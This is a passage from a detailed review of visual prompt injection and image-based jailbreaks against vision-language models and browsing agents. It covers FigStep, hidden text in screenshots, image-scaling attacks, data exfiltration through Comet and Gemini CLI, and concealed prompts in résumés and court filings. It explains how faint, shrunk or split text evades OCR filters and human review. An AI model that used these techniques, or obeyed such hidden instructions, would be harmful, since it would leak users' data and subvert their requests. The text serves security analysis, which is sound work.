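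Models read plain lettering much more easily. Gong and colleagues added heavy random noise to images of large black text on white. Their attack depended on the model reading that text, and its success rate stayed at 92% with LLaVA-1.5 and fell only from 90% to 86% with MiniGPT4 and from 82% to 76% with another open model, CogVLM.

Broader benchmarks show that reading ability remained uneven after 2023. On OCRBench v2, published in late 2024, most of the VLMs tested scored below 50 out of 100, though its questions also cover layout and reasoning, so low scores can reflect more than misread words. The Allen Institute for AI's olmOCR 2, a VLM trained specifically to transcribe documents, scored about 82 out of 100 on the institute's own benchmark in October 2025, but below 50 on old scans. Newer models may well do better. In *VoQA* (2026), models did worse when the question was part of the image,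 which suggests that reading text and using it correctly are still separate difficulties.

### GPT-4V and the blank square

OpenAI published the system card on 25 September 2023, as it was making GPT-4V widely available. The company had already considered that people might put forbidden requests into pictures, and had turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether they worked better that way. It noted that rules for spotting suspicious text would not work on an image. OpenAI reported that the model and its refusal system together reached the internal target of 100% on screenshots of requests that the model should refuse.

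OpenAI also ran uploaded images through an OCR tool and scored the extracted text for harmful content. The card describes tests on CAPTCHAs, and OpenAI treated success as both a sign of intelligence and a security concern.

These precautions mainly targeted users who wanted harmful answers. On 14 October, 19 days after the card appeared, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside demonstrated a different problem, instructions hidden in an image. He uploaded what looked like an empty white square and asked GPT-4V what it said. The model replied that it did not know and then mentioned a sale at Sephora, a cosmetics chain, because off-white text on the white background contained instructions to do both. In a post that DailyAI quoted, Goodside described the picture as an unobtrusive web page background that a visitor's assistant might encounter without the visitor noticing.

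The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* compared the lettering to a watermark and reported that people could not see it. Goodside's demonstration did not establish this, because it was a single exchange and did not test human readers. As the first section explained, someone who looks for large near-white letters may well find them. Goodside did show that GPT-4V could read text that a user would easily overlook, and could follow it instead of answering the user's question.

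OpenAI's OCR check might have missed the off-white words. Even a perfect transcript might not have helped, because an advertisement for a shop is not harmful content. This kind of moderation filter checks whether a sentence breaks a content rule. To stop a prompt injection, a system also has to determine who wrote the sentence and whether that person is allowed to give the model instructions.

*Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) discussed the demonstration the same day, along with others that used visible text. In one, a plain instruction in a picture overrode the user's request for a description. In another, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got GPT-4V to put a summary of a private conversation into a web address on his server. The chat program tried to load an image from that address and so sent him the summary. Willison was surprised that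 this still worked, since Rehberger had reported the leak to OpenAI in April. Daniel Feldman had meanwhile hidden an instruction in an image of a CV, whose author has an obvious reason to influence the reader's assistant.

Willison thought the underlying problem was that language models are gullible. They are useful because they follow instructions, but they had no reliable way to tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. The design of early VLMs made this hard to fix because the language model received the image and the user's words in one sequence, with no guarantee that it would treat the image only as material to describe.

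*(Ab)using Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, published in July 2023, had already demonstrated instruction injection through images on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Its method used computed changes to the image instead of readable words, and the models could follow the injected instruction while still answering questions about the picture correctly. Goodside's attack required no such computation or access to the model's internals, so anyone who could choose a text colour could have tried it. The demonstrations that Willison collected showed that the attack was possible, but none gave a success rate.

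### FigStep and the OCR check

FigStep, published in November 2023, measured a different attack, a jailbreak in which the user is the attacker. Gong and colleagues turned a forbidden question into the heading of an unfinished text, put that text in an image, and added a harmless typed request to complete it. The standard version of the attack does not hide the text in the image.

They tested it with 500 forbidden questions on ten topics, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked. The six open models were two versions of LLaVA-1.5, three of MiniGPT4 and one of CogVLM. Each question had five tries, and the attack succeeded if any of them produced a prohibited answer. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the researchers typed the questions. With a single try on a smaller set of 50 questions, the rate was 82% for one version of LLaVA-1.5 and at most about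 60% for MiniGPT4 and CogVLM.

The results behind the average also varied widely. One version of MiniGPT4 answered 83.4% of the typed questions and 85.2% of those in images, so it had little safety training to defeat. CogVLM went from 8.2% to 87.0%, but it had often failed to understand questions that came without a picture. The clearest evidence is the rise from 23.8% to 82.6% for the MiniGPT4 version built on Llama 2, a language model with much stricter safety training.

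To find out what caused the rise, the researchers compared several ways of presenting the same 50 questions. The table gives the ASR for one model from each family, including the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT4.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's text typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Question in the image, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
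| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Moving the words into an image made a large difference, as the second and fourth rows show. But with two of the three models, a direct question in an image did worse than the same question typed. Gong and colleagues think a direct question is more likely to trigger the safety training than a text to be completed. This result complicates the explanation in Schneider's blog post *Multimodal prompt injection* (2026), which attributes FigStep's success to models never having learned to refuse words in images.

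The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of harmless and forbidden questions. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT4, the representations formed two separate groups when the questions were typed but overlapped when the questions were presented using FigStep. This supports the view that safety training on text had not carried over fully to images. In CogVLM, the representations overlapped in every format, so this explanation does not clearly fit that model.

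Gong and colleagues then tried OCR as a defence. A common OCR program detected the text in about 89% of the images. Most of the failures came at the next step, when one safety classifier flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30%.

They also made a low-contrast version, with black letters on an almost black background. By W3C's formula, its contrast ratio is about 1.01:1, lower than in either of the 20-level examples, though the letters were large. According to an automated judge stricter than the human reviewers, its ASR was 64% for LLaVA-1.5, 68% for MiniGPT4 and 52% for CogVLM, compared with 72%, 72% and 64% for ordinary FigStep. The three models could evidently still read most of the text.

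With GPT-4V, which had the OCR check, the low-contrast version succeeded on 52% of the 50 questions, compared with 34% for the plain version. This would be expected if the faint text got past the check, although nobody outside OpenAI could observe which part of the system had failed. With the later GPT-4o, the rates were 56% and 48%, a difference of only four questions, which is too small to support a conclusion.

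The system card described the OCR check about two months before FigStep appeared, so Schneider is wrong to call the check OpenAI's response to FigStep. Gong and colleagues responded to the check with a follow-up that divided the text among several images and reached an ASR of 70% with GPT-4V and 62% with GPT-4o.

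## From 2024: hidden text reaches assistants and agents that act for a user

Most of the attacks of 2023 ended with a wrong or forbidden answer on the screen, where the user could read it. Johann Rehberger's leak went further because the chat program loaded a web address that GPT-4V had written. From 2024, developers gave models many more ways to act. That October, Anthropic released a trial version of its model Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Other companies built assistants that could open files, search a mailbox or fill in a form. Such a system is called an agent when it works through a task in several steps and chooses each step itself.

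An agent that uses a computer works in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the VLM with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model writes its next action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or opening a web address, in a fixed format. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the process. A 30-step task may involve 30 screenshots, and the user may not look at any of them.

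Someone who uploaded a picture to GPT-4V had usually looked at it first, so the text had to be faint enough to overlook. An agent can open a page that its user never sees, where even large black letters might go unnoticed. An agent can also do more harm by following the text. Goodside's white square made a chatbot mention a sale, which harmed nobody, but an agent that follows instructions in the same way could send an e-mail or move money. The attacker doesn't need a high success rate. If 10,000 assistants open a page and one in 200 follows the instructions in a picture on it, the attacker succeeds about 50 times.

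Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, is an example of how much such an assistant can access. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the browser for Perplexity before launch and describes the audit in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Comet's assistant could fetch web pages, control the browser and search the user's browsing history. Because the user was already logged in, the assistant could open their mailbox without a password.

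In April 2025 the auditors wrote web pages that made the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to the auditors' server when the user asked for a summary of the page. They wrote the instructions in ordinary page text and disguised them as security checks, system messages or requests from the user. One fake warning worked only because it contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it.

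Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said that the audit had helped the company close these gaps before launch. In August 2025, the browser maker Brave found another gap. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described how a web page could inject instructions into Comet. The Decoder reports that the attack hid commands in pages or comments and could steal e-mail addresses and one-time passwords. Brave competes with Perplexity and was developing its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest as well as expertise.

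### Faint text in a screenshot

The August attack used the page's text, which a filter can check for suspicious instructions. In October the same team got instructions into Comet through an image. Chaikin and Sahib divide this attack into four stages in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*.

The attacker puts a picture on a web page, with instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background. The user opens the page and uses a normal feature of the Comet browser to take a screenshot and ask the assistant about it. Some form of text recognition extracts the words, and they reach the language model with nothing to separate them from the user's question. The model then follows the instructions, using the browser's tools.

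Willison's note, also titled *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describes Brave's demonstration. The picture showed a yellow wall with wooden shutters, and the user asked who the author was. The assistant followed hidden instructions to find the user's e-mail address on their Perplexity account page, add it to a URL on another website, and open that URL. Whoever ran that website would then receive the e-mail address, as in Rehberger's leak.

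The same-origin policy, a long-standing browser rule against this kind of theft, stops a script on one website from reading another site's data. Chaikin and Sahib point out that the policy gives no protection here because the assistant acts with the user's own logins. When the assistant opens the user's account page, the browser handles it as the user's own request.

Brave's Chaikin and Sahib thought Comet might have used OCR to read the text, but they couldn't be sure because its code is not public. A separate OCR program would have given Perplexity a transcript of the screenshot that it could have filtered or labelled as untrusted, whereas a VLM reading the image directly may have left no transcript to check. Because OCR may have read the text, the case is weak evidence for the gap that DeepKeep claims to have found between scanners and models.

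The post also does not establish how well the text was hidden. It gives no exact colours or letter sizes, and Chaikin and Sahib report no test with human readers. Light blue and yellow differ in hue, which may have made the letters stand out, as it did in the images that Citizen Lab posted to WeChat. A user could easily have missed the words in a picture of a weathered wall, but it is unclear whether a user looking for them could have found them.

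Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice the next day that it would publish the details, and did so on 21 October. Its timeline lists no reply from Perplexity and no fix, and Willison found it unclear whether the company had mitigated the problem. Perplexity later introduced BrowseSafe, a detector for malicious instructions hidden in websites. The Decoder's account does not make clear whether BrowseSafe would catch words that exist only in a screenshot's pixels.

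The Comet attack required the user to take a screenshot. In the same post, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on another AI browser, Fellou, that only required the user to ask the browser to go to a page. Fellou then sent the page's contents to its language model, even if the user had not asked for a summary. It showed some resistance to hidden instructions, but it trusted visible text, so instructions in plain view could change what the assistant did. Checking only for concealed text would not have protected Fellou's users.

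### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) described images that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions after the AI system had shrunk them. A user who carefully inspected the full-size image could therefore miss an instruction that the model received.

Shrinking an image can erase small text, but it can also reveal text that was hard to see at full size. To reduce a picture to a quarter of its width and height, a program replaces every 16 pixels with one, using a fixed formula that may give some of the old pixels much more weight than others. Fine detail can then turn into a coarse pattern that was not noticeable before. A harmless form of this effect produces the wavy bands that can appear across a striped shirt in a photograph. In Trail of Bits' images, the pattern was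 writing, with much stronger contrast in the small copy than at full size.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, a Google program for using the Gemini model through typed commands. They connected it to Zapier, a service that passes data between applications, using a default configuration that approved every use of Zapier's tools without asking the user. When a user uploaded the prepared picture, Gemini CLI showed no preview. The model received the smaller copy, followed the instructions in it and had Zapier send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's e-mail address. A request for confirmation could have stopped the data from being sent, even after the model had accepted the instructions.

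Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI service Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. Vertex AI Studio displayed the uploaded picture at full size, so a user who checked it would not have seen the version the model received.

The instruction in Trail of Bits' images appears only after the system shrinks the upload, whereas near-white text is already present in the original file. A scanner that runs OCR on the original may therefore find no text, even if it reads faint text well. It needs to scan the same copy that the model receives. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the model's version of the image whenever a system has changed it.

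The attack has practical limits. Programs shrink images in different ways, so the researchers had to work out which method each system used and prepare a picture to suit it. Hidden text in a picture made for one system might not appear on another. The post lists systems on which the attack worked but gives no success rates. Fixed image sizes have also become less common in newer models, although the software around a model may still shrink uploads. Models that process a large image in tiles may still be vulnerable, since they usually receive a small overview as well.

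*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the summary of a later conference talk, extends the idea to other kinds of automatic processing, such as dithering, which imitates shades of colour with patterns of dots. Any step that changes an image between the user's screen and the model could cause the model to receive different content from what the user sees.

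### Hidden prompts in papers, résumés and court filings

Brave and Trail of Bits made their own attack images to test AI systems. The best-documented cases of real use involve PDFs, where white or tiny text usually reaches a model through the text layer. Mintz (2026), a US law firm, warns employers that applicants can also put instructions in a résumé's metadata, which is information about the file that does not appear on the page. These cases are good evidence that people want to influence AI readers without human readers noticing, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can read faint text in an image.

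In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden prompts in 17 academic papers with lead authors from 14 institutions, including Waseda University, KAIST, Peking University and Columbia University. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes the report. Most of the papers were in computer science. The prompts were one to three sentences long and asked AI reviewers for praise or told them to leave out weaknesses. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for marketers, identifies the papers as preprints on arXiv, a website where researchers often post work before peer review.

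A hidden prompt may not raise a paper's chances. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 trials in which models graded documents containing hidden instructions. The instructions had a negligible effect on most of the leading models, but long-winded instructions at the beginning or in the middle of the longer papers did affect Gemini 3 Pro's grades. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. An author cannot know which model a reviewer will use, and anyone who selects or searches the PDF's text may find the prompt.

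Much more evidence comes from job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector first used rules to find text in each PDF that was tiny, almost the colour of its background or nearly absent from the rendered page. A language model then classified each suspicious passage as either an attempt to manipulate AI screening or an accident of formatting.

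| Source of résumés | Period | Résumés | Flagged | Share | Share of flagged résumés with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-matching product | July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 993 | 1.19% | 9.5% |
| Employers' applicant-tracking systems | July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 1,037 | 0.91% | 4.3% |

The total of 2,030 is about 1% of the résumés. The Independent reports a figure of 1% from Greenhouse, another hiring platform, for applications with "resume hacks", a category that includes AI prompts. Most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found consisted of skills, work experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement, which could help a résumé match a keyword search. The researchers call this data injection and count it as prompt injection, even though it contains no instructions.

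Whether that label fits depends on the definition. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "prompt injection" for self-promotional text that adds no new qualifications, which would exclude a hidden list of invented skills. If the term covers only instructions, the shares in the table come to about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400.

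Hidden keywords also predate the models. In the applicant-tracking data, the share of flagged résumés was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were presumably trying to influence ordinary search software. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

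Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, their share of the applicant-matching data fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0%, so the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Recruiters therefore had more manipulated résumés to deal with, even though the average applicant was no more likely to submit one.

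The true share of résumés with hidden text could be a little below the 1% that Zhang and colleagues reported or several times higher, although they describe their figure as a conservative lower bound. They ran a second detector on part of the data, using a VLM to compare images of the pages with the extracted text. Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés, of which the first flagged 793. From a manual review of samples, the researchers estimated that about 683 of those were real cases. The second detector found another 41, bringing the total to about 724, slightly fewer than the first detector had flagged. The researchers also checked 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a rate of up to about 3%.

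Detectors that examine only the words did badly. On a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text, two general-purpose detectors for prompt injection caught 7 and 5 of the 100. A third caught 87, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the résumés it flagged contained hidden text. A hidden list of programming languages reads the same as a visible one, so a detector can identify it only by checking whether the text is visible.

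The study did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. The researchers had no hiring decisions for the résumés and chose not to test attacks on live hiring systems.

Courts have had fewer cases, but more is known about the people involved. On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion containing hidden text in a Connecticut court. The text instructed any AI model reviewing the motion to produce output that agreed with the filing. Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally*, says this appears to be the first confirmed prompt injection aimed at an American court. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the text was white and in 3-point type. It was discovered because someone at the court noticed that the filing had more blank space than the plaintiff's other documents.

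The judge, Walter Spader, wrote that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review records, and that the failure of the attempt did not excuse it. The plaintiff told the court that the instructions were an audit of its systems. According to the order quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, the plaintiff then hid more text in later filings as a joke. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, the model ruled against the motion. Asked afterwards about a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the instructions and ignored them. That question was leading, so the reply is poor evidence of what the model had noticed earlier, but its ruling did not follow the hidden text.

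The judge could refer to a Brazilian precedent from May 2026, when a labour court in Parauapebas dealt with two lawyers who had put white text in a petition. Techdirt reports that the lawyers were fined. Ward describes the instructions as addressed to the court's AI, but they asked for a superficial challenge to the petition, which would make more sense if the lawyers expected their opponents to draft a reply with AI.

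Companies have also tried the technique outside documents. In February 2026, Microsoft found that 31 companies had hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, according to Search Engine Journal. The prompts were meant to add the companies to the memory of users' assistants.

### Real attacks through pixels

None of these cases documents a real attack in which a model had to read hidden words from pixels. The closest examples are demonstrations by Goodside, Brave and Trail of Bits, who were all testing AI systems. Others may have used the method unnoticed, because faint text in an image is harder to find than hidden text in a PDF. 404 Media could download the Connecticut filings and recover the hidden sentences, but an investigator examining a picture would first have to suspect that it contained writing.

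The résumé count could not have found such an attack. Its main detector starts with the text elements stored in a PDF, which don't include sentences inside pictures. The second detector looks for extracted words that are missing from the page images, so it would also miss a sentence that appears only in a page image. It also uses the VLM in place of a human reader, and may report faint writing as visible if the VLM can read text that a person would overlook.

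In Connecticut, the judge sanctioned the plaintiff by withdrawing the right to file electronically and requiring all further documents on paper, which removes the text layer. White letters do not survive printing on white paper, but the plaintiff pointed out to 404 Media that light grey ones could, and that the clerk's office would then scan them into the court's system as an image.

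## 2025 and 2026: measuring how faint, small or skewed the text can be

Goodside, Brave and Trail of Bits showed that text in an image could steer a model, but not how often it worked or how faint the letters could get before it stopped working. In 2025 and 2026 several groups varied the size, colour or angle of the text and counted the results. Most of them reported the ASR, which combines two probabilities:

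ASR = P(read) × P(obey | read)

P(read) is the chance that the model reads the text correctly, and P(obey | read) is the chance that it then obeys the text. The formula assumes that a model never does what the text asks by coincidence, so an ASR of 60% means that the model read the text correctly at least 60% of the time. An ASR of zero could mean that the model couldn't read the text, or that it read the text but didn't obey it.

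None of the models in these studies is newer than 2025, so current ones may read better or obey less.

### Reading without obeying

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested twelve open models from four families on 2,000 photographs, each paired with a question, such as what object it showed or what colour something was. They printed an instruction on each photograph to give an irrelevant answer, and counted a success only if the model's whole response matched that answer. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the irrelevant answer about 90% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version gave it 0.3% of the time.

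The small models could read the text. When Cheng and colleagues asked them to output the instruction in the picture, they did so at a high rate. Their low ASR came from not following the instruction, although the strict scoring may exaggerate how often this happened, because it would have counted a full sentence containing the requested word as a failure.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, found much the same in a preliminary test with plainly visible text on a photograph of a tiger. Every model could report what the text said. Only LLaVA-NeXT 72B, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed a simple instruction to say something else, and only the two GPT models followed a harder one to describe a different animal. Zhu concludes that whether a model obeys depends on its number of parameters.

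That conclusion rests on a single example, the tiger, and Cheng and colleagues found exceptions. In the InternVL family, the attack success rate was 26.3% for the 38-billion-parameter model and 1.6% for the 78-billion one. In the Ovis family, it fell from 39.0% at 16 billion parameters to 14.3% at 34 billion. Very small models seem to follow few of the instructions in images, but above that size the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how often a model follows them.

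What the text asks for also matters. With the same lettering, GPT-4o gave the requested answer 76.5% of the time when that answer was "unknown" and 0.5% of the time when it was a word for self-harm. Cheng and colleagues also tested a typed instruction to ignore text in the image. When the requested answer was "sorry", this instruction lowered GPT-4o's ASR from 60.0% to 12.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 66.5% to 50.0%.

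*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), a Cisco study, tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak prompts, both typed and as black text on a white image. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the typed prompts but at most 7.7% of those in images, at any letter size. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 46.6% for typed prompts and at most 21.6% for images. The difference between typed and image prompts was much smaller for Mistral Large 3 and the small Qwen3-VL-4B. In FigStep, by contrast, moving forbidden questions into images had made open models comply more often. GPT-4o can presumably read large black letters on white, so its lower rate for images probably reflects refusals.

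The Cisco paper calls its attacks prompt injection, but the typed part of each request told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so by Willison's definition they are jailbreaks. The researchers switched off the cloud service's own guardrails, and their automated judge counted any useful information as a success, even if the model surrounded it with warnings. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a protected product would fail.

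### Small letters

Balakrishnan and colleagues used twelve letter sizes on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The table gives the ASR for six of those sizes and for typed prompts.

| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
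| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Success rises steeply up to a font size of about 10 pixels and then levels off. This fits the human minimum of about 4 by 4 samples per letter. In an ordinary sans-serif font, a lower-case "x" is about half as high as the font size, so it is about 3 pixels high at size 6, 4 at size 8 and 5 at size 10. Qwen3-VL evidently extracted some information from the text at size 6, perhaps by guessing words from their context.

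The researchers did not ask the models to transcribe the images, so the reading failures are inferred. The inference is natural, because it is hard to think of another reason why a model would refuse a request in 6-pixel letters but grant it in 10-pixel letters.

The size at which an attack stops working differs between models. When Cheng and colleagues reduced their text from 20 to 8 points, the attack success rate fell from 90.5% to 52.3% for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, but from 68.8% to 2.0% for the largest LLaVA model.

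Small text on photographs often fails even when it is brightly coloured. Nagaraja and colleagues put bright purple instructions on pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and sent them to GPT-4-turbo. Their twelve wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time in fairly large letters. They also tried eight of the best wordings at much smaller sizes. At 0.30 on their software's scale, 303 of 800 attempts (about 38%) succeeded. The rate fell to 10% at 0.20, and no attempts succeeded at 0.10. These scale values can't be compared with Cisco's pixel sizes without knowing the font and the dimensions of each picture.

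### Concealment against success

An attacker who hides text from people also weakens its effect on the model. Nagaraja and colleagues measured this trade-off by making the text's colour increasingly close to the background's.

| Colour of the text | Highest ASR |
|---|---|
| Bright purple | 100% |
| One colour close to the average of the area behind the text | 64% |
| A separate colour for each letter, close to the patch behind it | 25% |
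| Blended into the photograph pixel by pixel | 10% |

The 64% success rate depended partly on the wording. With the same colour and position, the researchers' usual instruction succeeded 41% of the time, and a version adapted to each photograph's contents succeeded 64% of the time. If both were equally legible, GPT-4-turbo read many of the faint instructions it did not follow, because P(read) was at least 0.64 and P(obey | read) for the usual instruction was therefore at most 0.41/0.64, or about 0.64.

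The 64% success rate was for text 20 levels brighter than the average background. At 15 levels the rate was 52%. Text that matched the background's average colour still succeeded 18% of the time. The backgrounds were photographs, so flat grey letters could stand out from mottled grey pavement by being smooth, even at the same average brightness.

These results have three limitations. GPT-4-turbo received each image without a question from a user, so the hidden text had no legitimate request to override. Later tests with a competing task are harder. The sample was also probably small. Nagaraja and colleagues sent every image five times, so 800 attempts with eight wordings would mean only 20 photographs. They also didn't have people check how hard the text was to see.

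Zhu's main experiment did include a question. LLaVA-NeXT 72B had to choose the breed of the cat or dog in each of 500 photographs from four options, and was right 91.0% of the time without an attack. Zhu then added faint text directing the model to one of the three wrong breeds, changing no colour value by more than a fixed number of levels out of 255. The table shows how often the model chose the breed named in the text. Its contrast ratios come from applying W3C's formula to darker letters on plain white.

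| Largest change | Contrast ratio on white | One copy of the text | Several copies | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 1.07:1 | 26.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 levels | 1.15:1 | 48.6% | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32 levels | 1.33:1 | 69.4% | 76.6% | 12.6% |

The model would have picked the named breed by coincidence about 3% of the time, since its 9% of errors were spread over three wrong answers. So even with one copy of the text, a change of only 8 levels was enough to redirect more than a quarter of the answers. But these are the best results from five letter sizes, and an attacker who could not test the sizes first would often do worse.

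Enlarging faint text can make it less effective. At 8 levels, a single copy succeeded 4.8% of the time at font size 10, 26.6% at size 30 and 17.4% at size 50. Larger letters cover more of the photograph, so they are more likely to cross fur, grass or an edge, where a difference of 8 levels is hard to detect. At 32 levels, success rates at sizes 30 and 50 were similar.

The last column is for optimised pixel noise. Zhu calculated it with a smaller model or with the image encoder alone, because calculating it for the 72-billion-parameter model would have taken too much computing power. Zhu's experiment shows that misleading a large model takes much less computing power with readable text than with optimised noise, but noise calculated for the large model itself might work as well as text or better.

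Zhu describes the altered pictures as covert enough to evade human detection but, like Nagaraja and colleagues, reports no test with viewers. On plain white, a difference of 8 levels gives a Michelson contrast of about 3.4%, above the human threshold of 1% to 2%, so someone looking for large letters on a plain background could find them. The uneven background of a photograph would make the letters harder to find for both people and the model.

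Cheng and colleagues tested even fainter text on plain backgrounds, putting near-white letters (level 250) on white and near-black letters (level 5) on black. The contrast ratios are about 1.04:1 and 1.03:1, and the Michelson contrasts are about 2% and 1.5%, close to the limit of what people can see. Most of the models still read the text correctly at a high rate. They did better with it than with text printed on photographs at 25% opacity, which is usually far easier to see. Black letters at that opacity on white, for example, appear at level 191, a contrast ratio of about 1.8:1. A plain background seems to help a model at least as much as strong contrast does.

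This is the best evidence among these studies that models can read text that people would struggle to see at all, but it concerns only reading. The request also told the models that the picture contained an instruction, so they had advance notice of the text, as Legge's readers did. It is less certain that a model would detect the same letters while answering another question. In the experiments that tested whether models obeyed the text, reducing the opacity from 100% to 25% lowered the ASR of the largest Qwen2.5-VL model from 90.3% to 49.0% and that of the largest LLaVA model from 68.8% to 24.7%.

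In Cisco's contrast test, Balakrishnan and colleagues halved the contrast of black text on white, and ASR changed by no more than 3.1 percentage points for any model. The letters were still about 128 levels from their background, more than six times the difference in the near-white sentence from the first section. The contrast ratio would be roughly 4:1 to 6:1, depending on the two greys, which is near W3C's minimum for comfortable reading. The result shows that VLMs don't need pure black on white, but it isn't evidence about text as faint as 1.2:1.

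Changes of 3 points are also within the experiment's own variation. The researchers tested undistorted 20-pixel text twice, once in the letter-size test and once as the baseline for the distortions. Qwen3-VL's ASR was 48.2% the first time and 43.4% the second.

### Tilted text and signs seen from the side

Rotation had a much larger effect than contrast in Cisco's experiment, as did heavy blur.

| Treatment of 20-pixel text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
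|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Rotated by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotated by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Balakrishnan and colleagues write that rotation affected GPT-4o and Claude less than Mistral and Qwen3-VL, but for Claude this is true only in percentage points. In relative terms, a 30° rotation cut Claude's ASR by 54%, compared with 49% for Mistral and 43% for Qwen3-VL. GPT-4o's ASR did not change, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

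Classical OCR can straighten lines tilted by 30°, but a VLM has no such step and depends on its training data including enough tilted text. A scanner that straightens the page first might therefore read rotated text better than the model it protects, while the model can read near-white text better than the scanner.

The best evidence on perspective distortion comes from *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026). Ling, Hu and colleagues put printed instructions on paper bags, posters and other objects in front of a small remote-controlled vehicle. A VLM chose where to drive using pictures from the vehicle's camera. The text was in plain view, so the experiment tested distortion, not concealment. Unusually, ten volunteers also rated how legible the text was in the pictures, from 1 (unrecognisable) to 5 (very clear).

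| Condition | Average legibility for people | ASR across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from straight ahead | 5 | 67–99% |
| Seen at 20° | 5 | 67–99% |
| Seen at 45° | 4 | 53–82% |
| Seen at 60° | 3 | 3–31% |
| Four metres away | 3 | 36–71% |
| At night | 3 | 55–97% |

In the last three rows, people found the text equally legible at 60°, at four metres and at night, but the attack did far worse at 60°. Something about a steep angle affects these models more than it affects people.

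A sign seen at an angle θ keeps only a fraction cos θ of its apparent width, about 71% at 45° and half at 60°, which partly explains the drop. But lost width alone probably doesn't account for it. The results from straight ahead resemble those at one and two metres, so the sign in the angle test was probably about that far away. At four metres its letters would have appeared at most half as wide and half as high, yet the attack succeeded more often at that distance than at 60°. The change in the letters' shape seems to have reduced the success rate further.

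Ling and colleagues nevertheless call their attack highly robust to real-world changes of viewpoint, which is true up to 45° at most. Their simulations, in which the attack success rate at 60° ranged from 5% to 76%, predicted the camera results poorly.

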